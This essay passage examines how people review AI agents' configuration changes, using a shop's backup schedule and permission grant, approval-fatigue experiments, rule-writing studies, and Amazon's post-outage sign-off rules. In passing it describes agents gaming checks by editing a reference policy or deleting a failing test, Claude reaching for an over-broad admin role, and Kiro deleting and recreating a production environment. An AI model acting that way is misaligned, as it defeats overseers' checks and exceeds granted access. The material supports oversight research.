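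*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk about Zelkova by speakers who built a simplified version, argued that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for cloud access policies. That may be true for the shop, where a short program could list all 318 permissions (106 actions on each of three stores) and look for the forbidden ones. A solver is more useful when policies contain conditions, overlapping "allow" and "deny" rules, or patterns that match unlimited numbers of names. In the message-queue example, a plain list of permissions would not show that anyone could send a message.

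The prohibitions in the reference policy need the same protection as the grants, whichever program does the checking. If the agent can edit that policy, it can make a failing grant pass by removing the line that forbids deletion.

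## Human authorship and human review

The shop's owner knows what the backup is for, which can't be determined from the files with a validator or solver. That is a reason to involve a person, but "human in the loop" can mean at least four practices: a person writes the setting, edits an agent's draft, approves a change that the software displays, or audits the job after it starts running.

### What each person would see

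| Practice | What the owner sees | What the owner could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the setting | The request and an empty file | That the server's clock runs on UTC |
| Editing a draft | A cron line, a grant and a script that already work | Whatever the draft leaves out, such as a time zone |
| Approving a change | One command or a few changed lines | Anything that depends on other files or later dates |
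| Auditing afterwards | Start times, stored files and the access log | Permissions that the job has but hasn't used |

People also make mistakes when they write a schedule by hand. The owner might write `30 2 * * *`, which on a UTC server would start the backup at 9:30 p.m. New York time in winter. That error is bigger than the agent's, but the owner could notice it the next morning from the time on the file, whereas the agent's line gives the right time until March, when daylight saving time begins.

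An owner who edits the agent's draft may well question `storage:*` because it appears in the text, but nothing in the draft prompts the owner to ask what happens in summer.

An audit could reveal the late start on 14 March, but only if the job's history uses New York time, because in UTC every start is at 07:30. An audit also finds an error only after it has happened, which is acceptable for a late backup but not for deleted orders.

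Many organisations seem to be letting AI act without human approval before they can fully audit what it does. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 21% have therefore dropped some approvals without being able to audit every action. The article quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells security software, on the results.

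### Why the changed lines look right

Someone who approves a configuration change usually sees a diff, a list of the lines that the change adds or removes. For the backup's schedule, the diff has one line:

```
+ 30 7 * * *  nightly-backup.sh
```

This line is wrong only in combination with the owner's request, the server's time zone and the date New York changes its clocks. None of these appears in the diff, because none is a changed line.

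A careful reviewer might look up the server's time zone and convert 07:30 UTC to New York time. In January the answer is 2:30 a.m., as the owner asked, so the check would make the reviewer more confident in a schedule that will be wrong once daylight saving time starts. The same thing could happen in April if the owner complains that the backup runs an hour late and the agent changes the 7 to a 6. The new diff would also look right, but the job would run on time only until November.

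### The argument for manual configuration

One response is that people should write such settings themselves. The argument has four premises:

1. Wrong settings do lasting harm that nobody sees at first.
2. Agents make such errors more often than people do, or make errors that are harder to see.
3. Automatic checks miss settings that are valid but not what the owner wanted.
4. People catch those settings.

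Xu and colleagues' study of latent errors supports the claim that wrong settings do lasting, unseen harm. This is a reason to check settings early, whether a person or an AI agent writes them.

Automatic checks miss errors of intent, as with the grant that passed both the validator and the scanner. But some newer checks can read the request. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude was once asked for read-only billing access and tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode detected the mismatch. A checker like this might also detect that the backup's schedule ignores New York's clock changes, because the request mentions New York. It could not determine whether the owner wants refunds in the backup, because the request doesn't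 specify this.

The other two premises, about agents' errors and people's ability to catch them, are the ones on which the argument depends most.

### Do agents make more errors than people?

There appears to be no published experiment in which people and agents write schedules, failure paths and permission grants for the same requests. The nearest comparison concerns infrastructure code. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) gave 100 deployment tasks to 12 model configurations, then ran three rule scanners on the 1,196 resulting files and on 634 files written by people.

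Shaw counted findings per declared resource, such as a server or a data store. Short files tend to have more findings per resource, so Shaw compared files of similar size. The models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings as the human-written ones. The gap was widest for files with a single resource (4.9 times) and narrowest for those with twenty or more (1.4 times, which could be due to chance).

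This is evidence against the models, but it has several limits. More than half of the tasks explicitly asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so some findings show that the model followed instructions. Without those tasks, every model still did worse than the human baseline, by a factor of at least 2.4. The human-written files were for different tasks and came from public collections that include reference examples, which may be more polished than everyday work. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas an agent could run a scanner and correct its file.

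Yeboah-Duako and Datta's findings on excess permissions and Mostofa and colleagues' on invalid policies show that people's own record is not a high standard.

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) gives a more favourable view of agents. The study covers 8,031 pull requests in which five coding agents changed files in YAML, a text format for settings. A third of those changes concerned pipelines, the automated jobs that build, test and release software.

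| | Pull requests that changed a pipeline | Other agent pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into the project | 67.77% | 71.80% |
| Successful builds | 75.59% | 74.87% |

The merge rates are based on 2,383 pull requests and a comparison group of 31,197 others, and the build rates are based on 99,930 runs. The difference in build rates is small enough that it could be due to chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code.

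Neither measure shows whether a configuration is correct. A merge shows that someone accepted the change, not that reviewers notice errors, and maintainers may reject a correct change because they don't want it. The overall gap also depends partly on which agents made the changes. Copilot's pipeline changes were merged more often than its other changes (58.67% against 40.92%), while Codex's pipeline changes were merged less often than its other changes. Codex had the highest merge rates in both groups.

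A build succeeds if its commands finish without reporting an error, so a pipeline can build successfully even if it has far too much access or its nightly job starts at the wrong hour. An agent could even make a build succeed by deleting the failing test. Ghaleb acknowledges that these measures may not fully capture correctness. The study also includes no pull requests written by people, so it can't show whether agents do better or worse than people.

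The claim that agents' errors are harder to see is plausible but untested. Models now write well-formed configuration most of the time, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes may produce no error message. The backup's cron line is one such mistake, but a single invented example can't show how common they are.

### How often people catch errors

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on approving agents' actions, hiring 1,053 testers to work on code with Claude. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

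Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

Anthropic sells the automated alternative to human review. The testers worked in a practice environment and had less to lose than people working on their own systems, so they might have been more careful with a real database. However, the commands were plainly dangerous, and a faulty cron line is much harder to recognise.

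Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more closely because a plan describes a whole piece of work, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

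Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

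Software should be careful about learning from approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because their trust is growing. If the owner approves twenty uploads in a row, the agent shouldn't infer that the owner would approve wider permissions.

People also make mistakes when they review a single policy without a stream of prompts. Vatsa and colleagues asked 41 software engineers and graduate students to review access policies in their raw form. One policy contained several narrow rules and one broad wildcard that opened every store. Only 25 participants (61%) listed everything the policy allowed. In another task, a new policy looked different from the old one but allowed the same requests, and only 18 participants (44%) saw that it allowed nothing more.

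These results don't support the claim that people reliably catch errors in commands or raw policies. None of the experiments tested schedules or asked people to review a job they had requested themselves, so the shop's owner might catch more errors.

### Rules that people write in advance

A person could write general rules instead of reviewing each change. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

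One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group first wrote four rules, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The options for each rule were "allow", "ask" and "never".

| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time deciding |
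|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model filtered the prompts | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Wrote rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote rules blocked the least. Its participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. The groups that wrote no rules approved 40% and 46%. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

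Yan recruited some extra participants only for the rule-writing group, so the groups were not fully random. The difference from the group with filtered prompts was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The result is still a warning for the shop. The rule "ask me before deleting anything" depends on the owner giving the right answer even on a busy afternoon, while "never delete a live order" leaves the owner nothing to decide at that moment.

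### Displays that show effects

Reviewers may do better if they see what a setting will do. For a schedule, the software could list the next ten start times. For the faulty Friday the 13th expression from earlier, `30 2 13 * 5`, a list from the start of 2027 would begin with 1, 8, 13, 15 and 22 January, and a reviewer who expected one run a year would quickly see the error.

The same display would miss the backup's error. Ten nightly starts in January all fall at 2:30 a.m. New York time, and the first late one is two months away. The list therefore also needs the first start after each clock change, in the owner's local time:

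```
Tue 12 Jan 2027    2:30 a.m.
Wed 13 Jan 2027    2:30 a.m.
    ...
Sun 14 Mar 2027    3:30 a.m.   clocks go forward
Sun  7 Nov 2027    2:30 a.m.   clocks go back
```

No experiment seems to have tested whether such previews help people catch scheduling errors. The argument for them is that they show the 3:30 start, which the diff doesn't.

Vatsa and colleagues directly tested whether readable summaries help people review access grants. Participants did the same two tasks first with the raw policies, then with a summary of what each policy allowed. With the summaries, all 41 listed the full scope of the broad policy, up from 25, and 39 saw that the rewritten policy added nothing, up from 18. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the researchers estimate that practice alone would have produced at most 33 correct answers on the first task and about 30 on the second.

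The tool first computes exactly which resources a policy allows access to, and a model then summarizes the result. Because the summary has to be accurate, another calculation measures how closely it matches the exact result. For important reviews, the researchers advise accepting only a perfect match.

A summary of the agent's original grant could list every new action the backup job would be able to take, including deleting live orders. The owner can object to that without knowing any policy language.

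The display can also repeat the original request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, which it built from the raw invoices. The request looks harmless by itself because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

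| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

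Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the data are also compatible with no difference. The better displays took about twice as long to read as the short description, and people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had more reason to stay alert than a reviewer who sees one bad change a month.

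A similar display for the backup could show the owner's words, "every night at 2:30 New York time", directly above a line saying that the job will start at 3:30 from 14 March to 6 November. The software should calculate that line from the schedule, because if the agent writes it, it may repeat the agent's mistake.

### Reviewing only high-risk changes

If people tire after 50 prompts, the software could ask them less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that first blocks anything a "deny" rule forbids, then lets through anything an "allow" rule covers, and sends the rest to a person. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo the action.

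In the shop, the gate could refuse any grant that lets a nightly job delete files. It could accept a completed template and show the owner every other new grant. Another option is to sort changes by the system they affect. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon planned temporary extra checks on changes to about 335 retail systems that directly affect customers.

In Yan's experiment, showing people fewer prompts did not appear to make them stricter. The group with filtered prompts saw 10 instead of 18, yet blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions. But 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so any benefit over a full working day remains untested.

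The filter can also be wrong. Yan built a separate program that sorts an agent's tools into categories by reading their descriptions. In a simulation, a rule that forbade a whole category failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it. A start time looks low-risk because anyone can change it back, so a filter might accept `30 7 * * *` without showing it to the owner. A rule that sends a person every schedule without a named time zone would prevent that.

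Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when a high-stakes change affects production infrastructure, despite the results of its own experiment.

### Requiring a second person

In March 2026, news reports suggested that Amazon had begun requiring a second person to approve some AI-assisted work. The company's retail site had suffered several outages, one lasting nearly six hours. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, said in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

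Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company also denied the sign-off rule for junior and mid-level engineers, so the rule remains disputed.

The causes are in dispute too. The note described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes, among other factors. The Financial Times reported that someone removed a reference to generative AI from a document for the meeting before it took place (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. If this account is right,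 requiring people to write their own settings would not have helped, because a person made the change and did not notice that the advice was wrong.

Amazon acknowledges a second-person rule in its cloud business. In December 2025, a tool that shows AWS customers their costs failed in one region. The Financial Times reported that the 13-hour interruption began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. The Stack quotes the company's explanation that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

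Afterwards, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Amazon has published no figures on whether the review prevents errors.

A second reviewer may help less than expected. Anthropic measured a 13.6% chance that a person would catch a dangerous command. If two people each had that chance and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would catch the command about 25% of the time. But their mistakes are likely to be related, because both see the same prompt. Several engineers had reviewed the release that later took down Cloudflare's resolver.

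A second person is more useful if they have a different source of information. Before the backup starts, someone in finance who hasn't seen the agent's work could write down when the file should arrive and what should happen if the export fails. The owner could then compare those answers with the list of start times and the results of a test failure.
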